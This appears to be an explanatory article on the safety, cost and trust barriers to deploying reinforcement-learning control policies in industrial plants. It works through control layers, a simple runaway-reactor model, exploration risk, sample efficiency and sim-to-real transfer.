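# Safety and trust barriers to using learned control policies in industrial plants

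## What would a learned policy do in a plant, and what controls the plant now?

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps chemical reactors, distillation columns, furnaces and power stations running steadily at the conditions people want. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as actively using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their desired values, or setpoints. In a reactor, for example, an input might be how far a coolant valve is open, an output might be the temperature, and a disturbance might be a change in the raw material.

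Every controller has a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. In most plants, engineers write that rule. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts the rule to score higher. The learned policy is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers have trained such policies for many kinds of process, mostly in simulation, but few of the policies have run real plants. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use. Training on a working plant is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Engineers cannot interpret the resulting network, and few methods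 can guarantee that it will stay within safety limits. How much each problem matters depends on which part of the plant's control the policy would take over.

### The layers of control

The lowest layer of a plant's control system consists of field devices: sensors that measure temperature, pressure and flow, and the valves and pumps that act on the process. Regulatory controllers form the next layer, and each one controls a single variable. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the basic loop as an instrument that measures the variable, a controller that compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a correction, and an actuator that applies it.

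The usual regulatory controller is the PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It computes

correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error,

where P, I and D are three numbers that an engineer tunes. The proportional term responds to the present error. Alone it tends to leave a steady offset, which the integral term removes by adding correction for as long as any error remains. The derivative term responds to an error that is growing quickly. The Taylor Instrument Company introduced the first general-purpose PID controller in 1939, and by AIChE's estimate some 5 billion PID loops now run around the world.

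A supervisory layer coordinates these loops. In most industries, according to Skogestad, it consists of standard elements built around PID controllers, such as one controller that supplies the setpoint of another. Refineries and petrochemical plants commonly use model predictive control (MPC) instead. At each step, an MPC controller uses an explicit mathematical model of the process to predict the outputs over some future period. It searches for the sequence of inputs that minimizes an objective function without breaking the constraints, applies the first input, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. The objective function is typically a weighted sum of squared deviations from setpoint and squared changes in the inputs, with the latter included to avoid unnecessary valve movement.

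Above that, some plants have real-time optimisation, which chooses the most profitable setpoints. It minimises the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products, usually with a detailed steady-state model of the plant. Skogestad reports that industrial plants usually lack this layer, although textbook diagrams always include it. In those plants, people choose the economic setpoints by hand, or engineers build simple economic logic into the control layer below.

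Each control layer passes setpoints to the layer below it and responds more slowly, so that the two don't interfere with each other. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a regulatory layer that acts within seconds, with each layer above it slower. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that a layer should respond between 4 and 10 times more slowly than the one beneath it. A simple loop completes 98.2 per cent of its response after four time constants, so at a ratio of 4 the lower layer has practically settled before the upper one moves again. At a ratio of 3 or less, the layers start to interact and performance degrades. A learned policy in any layer has to fit the same timing.

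Operators work across all the layers. In the first large continuous plants, one person stood at each valve. Today operators watch screens, respond to alarms, change setpoints, and switch a loop to manual when it is not working properly.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from these controls. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), training material from a supplier of control equipment, reproduces the international standard's scheme for such systems. Process design comes first, then the basic control system, then alarms and operator supervision, then the SIS and mechanical protection such as relief valves, and finally mitigation and emergency response. A learned policy would belong to the basic control system, and the SIS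 would remain above it.

That is only partly reassuring. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that plants rarely rely on protective measures alone, because they normally also need preventive measures to reduce the demand on the protective ones. If a policy kept the plant safe only by setting off the SIS every week, the plant would lose production at each shutdown and use up a margin that its designers meant for rare events.

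### A reactor that runs away

Many industrial reactions give off heat, and a hotter mixture reacts faster. Cooling cannot always keep up, because heat removal rises only linearly with temperature while heat production rises exponentially. HSE's rule of thumb is that the reaction rate, and so the rate of heat production, doubles with every 10 °C rise.

Heat output that doubles over ten degrees rises by about 7 per cent per degree, which can make a reactor unstable. Suppose the mixture is 50 degrees hotter than its coolant and the two heat flows balance exactly. If the mixture warms by one degree, the cooling removes 2 per cent more heat (one fiftieth), but the reaction produces 7 per cent more. The surplus warms the mixture further, so the reaction speeds up again. On these figures, the temperature returns to balance by itself only if the mixture is within about 14 degrees of the coolant,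 ignoring the slowing effect as the reactants run out. Large vessels are harder to cool than small ones, because doubling every dimension gives eight times the reacting volume but only four times the surface through which heat can leave. A runaway also builds up pressure that can burst the vessel, as HSE explains in its technical guidance, and this may be a greater danger than the high temperature itself.

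A deliberately simple model captures the instability, and the worked calculations in later sections use it too. Let x be the temperature above setpoint in kelvin, and let u be the extra cooling, which the controller can set anywhere from −4 to 4, a negative value meaning less cooling than usual. Let w be a disturbance, such as a warmer feed, of at most 0.5 in either direction. Each step lasts one minute, and

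next x = 1.05x − 0.5u + w.

The safety limit is that x must not exceed 10.

With no extra cooling and no disturbance, any deviation grows by 5 per cent a minute, so a reactor 1 K too hot passes the limit in 48 minutes. If the disturbance stays at its worst value of 0.5, a reactor that starts at its setpoint passes the limit in 15 minutes. Full cooling removes 2 K a minute, which is enough to lower the temperature even against the worst disturbance as long as x is below 30. Above 30, no action can lower the temperature while that disturbance lasts. The model understates the danger in one respect, because its growth rate stays at 5 per cent, while the rate in a real runaway climbs.

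An ordinary controller handles this reactor easily. One example is the rule u = x, which is a PID controller with only its proportional term. With this rule, the equation becomes next x = 0.55x + w, and a temperature that starts at the setpoint stays within 1.11 K of it. If w stays at 0.5, x settles at 1.11, an offset that an integral term would remove.

### How reinforcement learning would find a rule

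*Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. The *agent* is the learning program and the *environment* is the process. The *state* describes the process at a given moment. Here it is x alone, though a real reactor's state would include concentrations and much else. The *action* is u. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. For the reactor, the reward could be −x² each minute, so that any departure from setpoint lowers the reward and large departures lower it much more.

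The agent's aim is the largest total reward over time, the *return*. Rewards far in the future usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A policy's *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the policy runs from then on. With no disturbance and γ very close to 1, the rule u = x has a value of about −1.43x², and the gentler rule u = 0.5x has a value of about −2.78x². Starting 4 K above setpoint, these values are about −23 and −44, so the first rule is better. Here the values can be calculated directly from the reactor's equation, but an RL algorithm has to estimate them from experience. It uses the condition that the value of a state must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The algorithm adjusts its estimates until the two sides roughly agree, and shifts the policy towards the actions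 with higher estimates.

The best rule under this reward is u = 2.1x, which returns the temperature to setpoint in one minute whenever the deviation is below about 1.9 K. It also opens the cooling valve fully for a deviation of that size, because the reward doesn't penalize abrupt valve movements. To limit them, an engineer has to add a penalty for movement to the reward, much as MPC does in its objective function.

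Learning proceeds in *episodes*, each a run from a starting state to an end, such as one batch or one simulated day. It also needs *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out what they do. *A review On reinforcement learning* (Nian, Liu and Huang, 2020) describes the difficulty of deciding how long to explore. The agent begins with no knowledge, and in a noisy process it must visit each state many times before its estimates are reliable. If it stops exploring too early, it settles on a mediocre policy, and if it continues too long, it gives up reward. On the reactor, exploring includes holding back cooling from a mixture that is already too hot.

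### Why anyone wants it

PID and MPC work, so there has to be a reason to replace them. One reason is that many processes are nonlinear and behave quite differently at different temperatures or loads, while engineers tune a PID loop around one operating point and the model inside an MPC controller is typically linear. In *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) say that industry is drawn to machine learning partly by the hope that it will scale beyond linear methods and make operation more autonomous and consistent. They also point out that building models from physics and chemistry takes a great deal of labour. Those models then need upkeep as equipment ages, which Skogestad also counts against MPC.

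Another reason is computation time. An MPC controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which may take too long for a large, uncertain process. Engineers then shorten how far ahead it predicts, which can lead to choices that are poor in the long run. A learned policy moves the heavy calculation to the training stage, so in use the network only has to evaluate a formula. Nian and colleagues regard this as a main attraction of RL.

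These arguments are weaker than they first appear. Training a policy for a complex process can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so most of it happens in a simulator, which is itself a model that somebody has to build. Nian and colleagues add that a policy trained in a simulator should not be expected to beat an MPC controller designed on the same model, if the MPC controller finds the true optimum. The case for RL is therefore strongest where MPC cannot find that optimum in the time available because the problem is too large or too uncertain, or where data from the real plant can add something that the model lacks. As some evidence of the first case, Bloor and colleagues cite work in which learned policies outperformed nonlinear MPC on three uncertain bioprocess problems, with far less computation during operation.

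### Three places to put a learned policy

In the most direct arrangement, the policy moves the valves itself, in place of a PID or MPC controller. Only the physical limits of the valve and, later, the SIS then restrict the effect of a bad output. On the example reactor at x = 8, a single output of u = −4 takes the temperature to 10.4 in one minute with no disturbance. A network could produce such an output even if it had behaved perfectly in every tested state.

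A policy can instead choose setpoints and leave the valves to conventional controllers. Suppose the policy picks a target r for the reactor, in kelvin above the normal setpoint, and a fixed loop applies u = x − 0.9r, within the limits of the valve. The temperature then moves towards r and settles within 1.11 K of it. If engineers cap r at 8.8, x stays below 9.92 whatever targets the policy picks, provided it starts below that level. The cap takes one line of code and requires no understanding of the network. The guarantee depends on the fixed loop working as designed, and the policy can still waste energy or spoil the product. Bloor and colleagues consider setpoint scheduling the natural place for RL in well-understood processes, where proven controllers can keep the process stable. They see a stronger case for learning the control policy directly where good physical models do not exist.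 Policies for those processes are also the hardest to check before they run.

The third option is to let the policy tune an existing controller. Bloor and colleagues describe a scheme in which an agent trains on a wide range of simulated processes, then adjusts a controller's settings on a process that is new to it. The operators keep a type of controller they know, with settings they can read off a screen. Bad settings can still do harm. With the rule u = Kx, the example reactor is stable only for K between 0.1 and 4.1. Below that range the cooling is too weak to stop the runaway, and above it each correction overshoots by more than the last. If engineers restrict the policy to values of K from 0.5 to 2, a reactor that starts at its setpoint stays within 2.5 kelvin of it, even if the policy changes K every minute. Real loops have delays and several interacting variables, so switching rapidly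 between settings that are each safe alone can make them unstable. Engineers therefore also need to limit how fast the policy can change the settings.

### What "safe" can mean

Bloor and colleagues draw two distinctions between claims that a learned policy is safe. The first is between statistical safety, where the policy satisfies the constraints in expectation, and hard safety, where it satisfies them at every time step. Guarantees that hold with a stated probability also count as statistical. If a policy for the reactor may exceed the temperature limit for one minute a day on average, it can run for nine days without a violation, overheat for ten minutes on the tenth, and still meet that standard. A policy that respects the limit with 99.9 per cent probability in any given minute nearly meets it too, since it is expected to violate the limit in about 1.4 of the 1,440 minutes in a day.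 Such violations may be acceptable when the limit protects product quality, but when a reaction can run away, a single one may burst the vessel.

The rule u = x is safe in the hard sense because the arithmetic holds for every possible sequence of disturbances, provided that w never exceeds 0.5 and the cooling responds as the equation specifies. If the coolant pump stops, the guarantee no longer holds, and the reactor can be over its limit 15 minutes later. Hard safety always depends on conditions like these, and the SIS is there in case they fail.

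The second distinction is between training safety, which covers exploration, and deployment safety, which covers the finished policy in use. A policy that never breaks a limit in service may have broken it hundreds of times while learning. If it learned in a simulator, those violations did no harm, but its safety in service then depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant. Bloor and colleagues judge that process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, while the standard methods for learning under constraints mainly offer statistical safety for the finished policy.

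## Why is it so costly to let a policy learn on the plant itself?

A policy that adjusts a reactor once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a million decisions take 694 days. Reinforcement learning's best-known successes were in games, where a program can start another round immediately. A chemical reaction may take hours or days to finish, as *Model-free safe reinforcement learning for chemical processes using Gaussian processes* (Savage, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out. The plant also has to keep making product while the policy learns.

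### Why learning takes so many trials

One reason is that noise makes the effect of a small change to a policy slow to detect. Suppose the disturbance in the example reactor takes a new random value each minute, anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 with equal probability, and an engineer wants to know whether u = 1.2x controls the temperature better than u = x. With a reward of −x², the long-run average is −0.119 a minute for u = x and −0.104 for u = 1.2x, so the stronger rule is better. But chance alone shifts the reward in any one minute by more than 0.1. The engineer would have to run each rule for about 1,000 minutes, or 33 hours in total, before the gap between the averages reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for believing a difference.

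RL algorithms adjust all the numbers in a neural network at once, in the direction that looks best from recent experience, so they don't need 33 hours for each. But estimating the direction for all the numbers at once makes the estimate noisy, and Bloor and colleagues warn in their survey that this noise can make training unstable. Many algorithms reduce the noise by learning a value function alongside the policy, which introduces some bias while the value function is still inaccurate.

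Delayed rewards make the noise harder to deal with. In the simulated reactor that Savage and colleagues used, the policy sets a feed rate and a heat-exchanger temperature every 24 minutes during a four-hour batch, and the score depends only on the final amount of product. A poor score can't by itself be traced to any one of the ten decisions that produced it. *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2019) mentions much slower systems, with control steps of an hour or even several months and rewards that arrive later still.

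Learning also takes more data when a plant has more variables. That batch reactor has five state variables and two inputs. If an algorithm divided each variable into ten levels and kept a table of every combination, the table would have ten million entries, and visiting each one once, at 24 minutes a visit, would take 456 years. Neural networks avoid the table by applying what they learn in one state to similar states, but the data they need still grows steeply with the number of variables, and a distillation column may have hundreds.

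Experience also goes out of date as the policy improves. On the example reactor, a return of −44 recorded under u = 0.5x is wrong once training changes the policy to u = x, which gives −23 from the same starting point. Some algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), therefore learn only from data that the current policy just produced, and discard most of it after one update. Others, such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), store individual transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and reuse them. Devarakonda and colleagues note that such a store can hold millions of transitions. These stay valid when the policy changes, as long as the plant has not, but the old policy may seldom have visited the states that the new one reaches.

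### How much practice published studies used

Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, trained SAC, PPO and DDPG on several simulated processes for 50,000 steps each, which they considered a lot for such problems. On a stirred-tank reactor, SAC and DDPG came close to the performance of an MPC controller with a perfect model. On an extraction column, SAC again came close, but PPO stayed well off its setpoint throughout. In *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the benchmark policy for each simulated building was trained for ten simulated years. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026), in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, gave neural-network methods 2,000 episodes and a more sample-efficient family of methods 300.

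| Simulated process | Algorithm | Training | Equivalent time on one real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | SAC, PPO, DDPG | 50,000 steps of 25 seconds | 14 days |
| Extraction column | SAC, PPO, DDPG | 50,000 steps of one hour | 5.7 years |
| Building energy system | SAC | 10 years | 10 years |
| Semi-batch reactor | SAC, DDPG and other neural-network methods | 2,000 batches | 333 days |
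| Semi-batch reactor | Gaussian-process Q-learning | 300 batches | 50 days |

The last two durations assume four-hour batches with no cleaning in between. The researchers set all five budgets, so a policy may have become usable before its budget ran out.

However, the table leaves out the runs needed to choose an algorithm and its settings. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) compared two algorithms on a compressed-air system. PPO learned quickly, while SAC failed to converge reliably even after tuning, which is the reverse of the result on the extraction column. Engineers can't be sure in advance which algorithm will suit their process, and on a real plant a failed attempt would take as long as a successful one.

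### What a trial costs

An exploratory action can reduce throughput or make off-specification product that the plant has to reprocess or throw away. Frequent changes wear out valves, and a bad enough action trips the safety instrumented system (SIS) and stops production. The cost varies from plant to plant, but it can be expressed in batches. Suppose a trial batch is worth 10 per cent less than a normal one, and the finished policy will earn 2 per cent more per batch than the existing controller. The plant then needs five batches under the finished policy to recover the loss from each trial. At four hours a batch, that takes 250 days for 300 trials and 4.6 years for 2,000. One shutdown that loses a day's production, or six batches, adds 50 days.

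Performance can drop during exploration even in simulation. Bloor, Savage and colleagues (2025) found in *A Subset Selection Strategy for Gaussian Process Q-Learning of Process Optimization* that performance fell over the first five training batches because the agent was trying uncertain actions.

Building an MPC model also has a cost of this kind. Engineers run a plant test, in which they move the inputs by small amounts and fit a model to the recorded response of the outputs. On the example reactor, they could leave the rule u = x running and add or subtract 1 at random each minute. The temperature would stay within 2.2 K of setpoint for any sequence of disturbances. After two hours, they could estimate the effect of the cooling to within about 10 per cent. The best rule of the form u = Kx has K = 2.1, and the value of K calculated from their model would fall between 1.9 and 2.3 about nineteen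 times in twenty.

Two hours of testing therefore achieves more than the 33 hours of comparing scores. The test is faster because engineers can use every minute of data to learn how the temperature responds to the cooling, while comparing scores uses only the reward. Its speed also depends on the engineers knowing the form of the equation. A real plant has delays, many interacting inputs and slower responses, so its tests take much longer.

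### Why exploration is dangerous

Suppose the example reactor is 6 K above setpoint with no disturbance, and the agent tries u = −4, the largest possible cut in cooling, to find out what happens. The temperature rises to 1.05 × 6 + 2 = 8.3 K above setpoint. If the agent makes the same choice again, the temperature reaches 1.05 × 8.3 + 2 = 10.7 K above setpoint, which is past the limit.

A single trial of this sort would do no harm, since full cooling from 8.3 K brings the temperature down to 6.7 K a minute later. The danger comes from several bad choices in a row. If the agent starts at 6 K and picks two actions in a row at random from the whole range, the temperature ends above the limit about 15 times in a thousand. Some exploration schemes make such runs more likely. DDPG, for example, commonly adds a slowly drifting random signal, so each exploratory action tends to resemble the one before.

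Engineers can put a penalty for violations into the reward, but an agent that starts with no data discovers the penalty by breaking the limit. They can also restrict exploration. An agent that may deviate from u = x by at most 1 keeps the temperature within 2.2 K, as in the plant test. But it collects no data on how the reactor behaves at 8 K, where a wrong action does the most damage, so the policy remains untrained for abnormal conditions.

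### Learning that expires

The calculations so far assume that the reactor stays the same. In a real one, deposits build up on the cooling surfaces, catalysts lose activity and the composition of the feed changes. Suppose deposits reduce the effect of each unit of cooling from 0.5 to 0.3, and a more reactive feed raises the growth rate from 5 to 10 per cent a minute. The equation becomes

next x = 1.1x − 0.3u + w.

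Under the worst disturbance, full cooling can now lower the temperature only when it is less than 7 K above setpoint, compared with 30 K before. A policy that learned to tolerate 8 K on the clean reactor could let the temperature rise that far, and 12 minutes later the temperature could be over the limit even with the cooling valve fully open.

Slow learning makes this worse. A policy that trains for 694 days finishes on a plant nearly two years older, and its earliest data may no longer match the equipment. Sudden changes are also a problem. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning*, say that conventional deep RL (RL with neural networks) adapts poorly when a process switches to a different operating mode. The policy can keep learning in service, but then it must also keep exploring, and the operator has to keep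 paying for trials.

### Learning a model as well as a policy

Model-based RL gets more from each trial by using the data as a plant test does. The agent learns a model of the process, then practises on the model. The survey by Bloor and colleagues presents an architecture called Dyna as the basic example. The agent acts on the plant and records the result. It uses that record to improve its model, which predicts the next state and the reward, and also to update its value estimates. Then it generates artificial transitions with the model and updates the estimates from those as well. In the version based on Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, each update is

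Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u)].

Q(x, u) is the return the agent expects if it takes action u in state x and the best available actions afterwards. The reward is r, the next state is x′, and the maximum is over the next action u′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. For an artificial transition, r and x′ come from the model instead of the plant. If the agent makes 49 artificial updates for every real one, a million updates take 20,000 minutes on the plant, or about two weeks.

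The main weakness of practising on a model is that the model may be wrong. Suppose an agent on the example reactor fits the equation next x = ax − bu to only two minutes of data. With u = 1, the temperature goes from 2 to 1.1, and with u = 2 it goes from 1 to 0.55. The only values that fit are a = 0.55 and b = 0, which describe a reactor that cools by itself and a valve that does nothing. In fact, disturbances of −0.5 and 0.5 distorted the two readings. Practising on this model would not teach a policy to cool the reactor.

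More data would correct that mistake, but small errors also grow over long predictions. If an uncooled reactor starts 1 K above setpoint, a model with a growth rate of 4 per cent instead of 5 predicts that it will be 6.6 K above after 48 minutes, when it will really be 10.4 K above. Some methods therefore use the model only for short stretches that begin from states recorded on the plant. Simulators that engineers build by hand have the same problem.

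### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a quantity from recorded examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new case. It attaches a standard deviation to each prediction, which grows with distance from the recorded data. This helps when data are scarce, because the agent can use it to identify which predictions are well supported by the data.

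A method called PILCO uses a Gaussian process as the plant model and takes its uncertainty into account when improving the policy. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts such a model inside an MPC controller for batch processes. Savage and colleagues skipped the plant model and used Gaussian processes to predict the return itself, with a separate one for each of the ten decisions in a batch. Others predicted how far the reactor would exceed its limits of 420 K and 800 litres. At each decision, the agent chose the action with the highest value of

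expected return + β × its standard deviation − ω × (predicted violation + its standard deviation),

where the last term applies to each limit and counts only when it is positive. A larger β makes the agent explore more, and ω sets the weight of the penalty.

The researchers ran every trial in simulation, starting with 20 batches whose inputs were spread across the whole permitted range. In the next 100, the agent chose the actions and learned after each batch. On a single real reactor, those 100 batches would take about 16 days and the initial 20 another three. The computation took 35 minutes on a laptop.

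The agent found an effective policy, but its safety record was mixed. Over the last 50 batches the reactor mostly stayed within its limits, but the average temperature rose slightly above the 420 K limit near the end of the batch, so many individual batches must have exceeded it too. Savage and colleagues expected better tuning to remove the excess. The safety margin was only one standard deviation, which gives about 84 per cent confidence in each prediction even if the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The 20 initial batches had no such margin, because the agent had no data on violations yet. The researchers suggest that a plant could start from its historical records instead, which a later section examines.

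Later work on the same simulated reactor needed fewer batches. The 2025 study by Bloor and colleagues started with 10, 20 or 30 batches and trained on 25 more. With 30 initial batches, or 55 in all (about nine days of production), the policy almost matched an MPC controller that had a perfect model. Much of the improvement came from updating the estimates at each step of the batch, whereas Savage and colleagues had used the batch's total. The method also discards data from poor batches while keeping the rest varied. It assumes the process does not change from one batch to the next.

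Savage and colleagues wrote that a neural network would need many more trials, but they did not test one. The 2026 study by Bloor and colleagues supplies the comparison, on five simulated problems. Its method sets the learning rate automatically as

α = v / (v + λ),

where v is the variance of the current estimate and λ is the variance of the noise in the new result. If v is 4 and λ is 1, the estimate moves 80 per cent of the way to the new result. If λ is 16, it moves 20 per cent. The agent therefore learns quickly from reliable data and slowly from noisy data, and nobody has to spend trials on tuning the rate.

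Within 300 episodes, the Gaussian-process method reached 77 per cent of the performance thresholds the researchers had set. Only one neural-network method reached as many, and it needed 2,000 episodes. On the semi-batch reactor, two neural-network methods passed more thresholds, also after 2,000 episodes. Gaussian processes therefore have a clear advantage when trials are expensive, though neural networks may find a better policy when trials cost almost nothing, as in a simulator.

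These methods also have limits. The computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the amount of data, although approximations reduce this. Bloor and colleagues proved that their estimates converge under certain assumptions, but the number of episodes needed before the guarantee applies grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. Their benchmarks also penalise violations without preventing them. However, Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, has relied on small numbers of trials in real plants, as a later section describes.

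### Learning from similar processes

A plant may have hundreds of control loops that differ in speed and strength but behave in broadly similar ways. The tuning scheme in the previous section uses this similarity through meta-learning, in which one agent trains on a family of simulated processes and then needs little practice on a new process from that family. McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, developed the scheme for controllers with only the proportional and integral terms of a PID. Their agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. As the agent observes a loop, its memory comes to represent how that process responds, and the agent adjusts the controller's settings to match.

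*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems* (2022) extends the approach to full PID controllers. The agent tunes the running loop without a separate plant test and retunes it if the process changes, which addresses the problem of learning that goes out of date. Training also includes a penalty that encourages the agent to settle on constant settings. Without it, the agent could change the settings at every step in response to the latest measurement, in effect becoming a neural-network controller itself.

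This approach removes most of the exploration from the plant. The agent only has to recognise what kind of process it is controlling, so it no longer has to try extreme actions there. How well it performs depends on the family of processes it was trained on, and Bloor and colleagues note in their survey that a process well outside that family may require more training data. For example, a loop with a sticking valve could respond unlike any simulated process in the family, and the agent would then misidentify the process and choose settings for a different one.

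## Can a simulator replace practice on the plant?

A computer can simulate a million steps of the example reactor in seconds, and a simulated runaway damages nothing. Most teams that transfer a learned controller to a plant therefore train it on a model first, then do any further training on the real equipment. Lin and colleagues describe this as the most common approach. Its weakness is the simulation-to-reality gap, the loss of performance or safety when a policy trained in a simulator runs on the real plant.

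### From model to plant

Engineers first build the model, either from physical laws such as conservation of energy or by fitting a general formula to plant data. They then calibrate it by feeding it the inputs that the plant received over some recorded period and adjusting uncertain numbers, such as a heat-transfer coefficient, until the simulated outputs agree with the measured ones. Finally, they check the model against a second recorded period that they did not use for fitting.

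After training come stress tests, in which engineers run the policy through faults and disturbances that it did not meet in training. Bloor and colleagues included such a test in their PC-Gym benchmark. They trained two policies on a simulated reactor whose feed temperature could jump to anywhere between 330 and 370 K. Within that range, the SAC policy rejected disturbances better than the DDPG policy. When the feed jumped to 375 K, only five degrees outside the range, the SAC policy reacted so aggressively that the reactor temperature spiked, and DDPG became the better of the two. Engineers who had tested only inside the training range would have picked the wrong policy. (Large numbers of simulated runs can also support a statistical claim about safety, which a later section examines.)

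The policy then runs on live plant data without controlling the plant. In this *shadow mode*, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the existing controller acts while the new policy logs what it would have done. A related test needs only old records. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes an "advisor mode" in which a controller receives the recorded state at each step of a past batch and gives advice. The replay then moves to the next recorded state regardless of that advice.

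Shadow mode can expose broken sensors, wrong units and absurd outputs, but it doesn't test how the plant would respond to the policy's actions. Suppose the rule u = x runs the example reactor while a learned policy, u = 0.08x, runs in its shadow. The temperature stays within 1.11 K of setpoint, so the two rules never differ by more than about 1 on a valve range of −4 to 4, and the learned one just looks gentle. If it took control, its cooling would be too weak to stop the runaway, and under the worst disturbance the reactor would pass its limit in 19 minutes. Shadow mode also doesn't show what the policy would do at 8 K from setpoint, because the existing controller never lets the temperature get there.

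For that reason, the policy should have only limited control of the real plant at first. Engineers can keep the conventional controller and let the policy add a small correction to its output, which is called residual reinforcement learning. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites researchers who combined a PID controller with a learned correction, trained it in simulation, and transferred it to a real blimp. On the example reactor, a correction of at most 1 keeps the temperature within 2.2 K, as in the plant test of the previous section. If the results are good, engineers can raise the cap to 2, which keeps the temperature within 3.3 K. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the switch back to the old controller.

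### Training on many plants at once

Suppose an RL algorithm finds the example reactor's best rule, u = 2.1x, in a simulator where each unit of cooling lowers the temperature by 0.5 K, but on the real reactor each unit lowers it by 1.0 K. Because the rule is tuned exactly to the simulator, each correction on the real reactor overshoots and leaves a deviation 5 per cent larger than the original, on the other side of the setpoint. Even without a disturbance, the temperature ends up swinging by about 2 K in each direction every minute, with the valve moving from one end of its range to the other.

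The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for the simulator's uncertain parameters, so the policy has to cope with a whole family of plants. *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025) applies it to a bioprocess. In episode k, the simulation uses

parameters in episode k = best estimates + random errors,

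where the errors follow a normal distribution whose width reflects expert knowledge or data. The starting conditions vary in the same way, to represent measurement errors and differences between one culture and the next.

If the effect of cooling on the example reactor varies uniformly between 0.3 and 1.0 during training, the best rule of the form u = Kx has K of about 1.5. This rule is stable over the whole range, but on a reactor where the effect is 0.5, the average squared deviation is 10 per cent larger than with u = 2.1x.

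*GzDRL* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. The researchers varied the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10 per cent. The policy trained on varied drones scored lower during training than one trained on a fixed drone (398 against 428), but higher over 1,000 test episodes with varied drones (643 against 440). Scores varied widely between episodes. *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025), which studied a small consumer robot, found that randomisation widened the range of robots the policy could control but increased the mismatch near the nominal parameters, the values engineers expect the real machine to have.

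Some theory limits how large the remaining gap can be. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds assume that the policy chooses from a finite list of actions, whereas a control valve can take any position in its range.

Randomising parameters also leaves the form of the equations unchanged. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a known model structure from structural uncertainty, where the equations may be wrong. Suppose the temperature sensor on the example reactor lags by one minute, but the simulator omits the lag. The randomised rule u = 1.5x is then unstable whenever a unit of cooling removes more than 0.67 K, which is well inside the range used in training. Engineers can randomise the lag too, but only if they have thought to include it in the simulator.

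### Adapting the policy on the plant

A team can accept that the model is wrong and correct the policy with a few real batches, instead of preparing it for every possible plant. *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea into a two-stage method. The policy is a recurrent neural network that receives recent measurements and actions and outputs an average and a spread for each control input. The controller draws the input at random from that distribution, so a wider spread makes the policy explore more.

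In the first stage, the policy trains on an approximate model. The algorithm runs a set of batches, compares each batch's score with the set's average, and adjusts the network to make the actions in above-average batches more likely. In their first test, the researchers did this 100 times with 800 simulated batches each time, for a total of 80,000. In the second stage, they froze the early layers of the network and retrained only the last ones on the plant, with four rounds of 25 batches. Freezing the early layers reduces the data needed and protects what the policy learned in the first stage, which could be ruined by retraining the whole network on so few batches.

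The plant was itself a simulation, with a more complicated reaction equation than the approximate model and random disturbances that the model lacked. After the four rounds, the policy reached a product concentration of 0.591. The best possible value without disturbances was 0.583, so the policy had essentially no room left to improve. It outperformed a nonlinear MPC controller even before the second stage began. Petsagkourakis and colleagues attribute this to RL's ability to account for future uncertainty and its own later corrections. That explanation is not entirely convincing for this test, because the approximate model contained no disturbances and the only randomness in the first stage came from the policy's own exploration.

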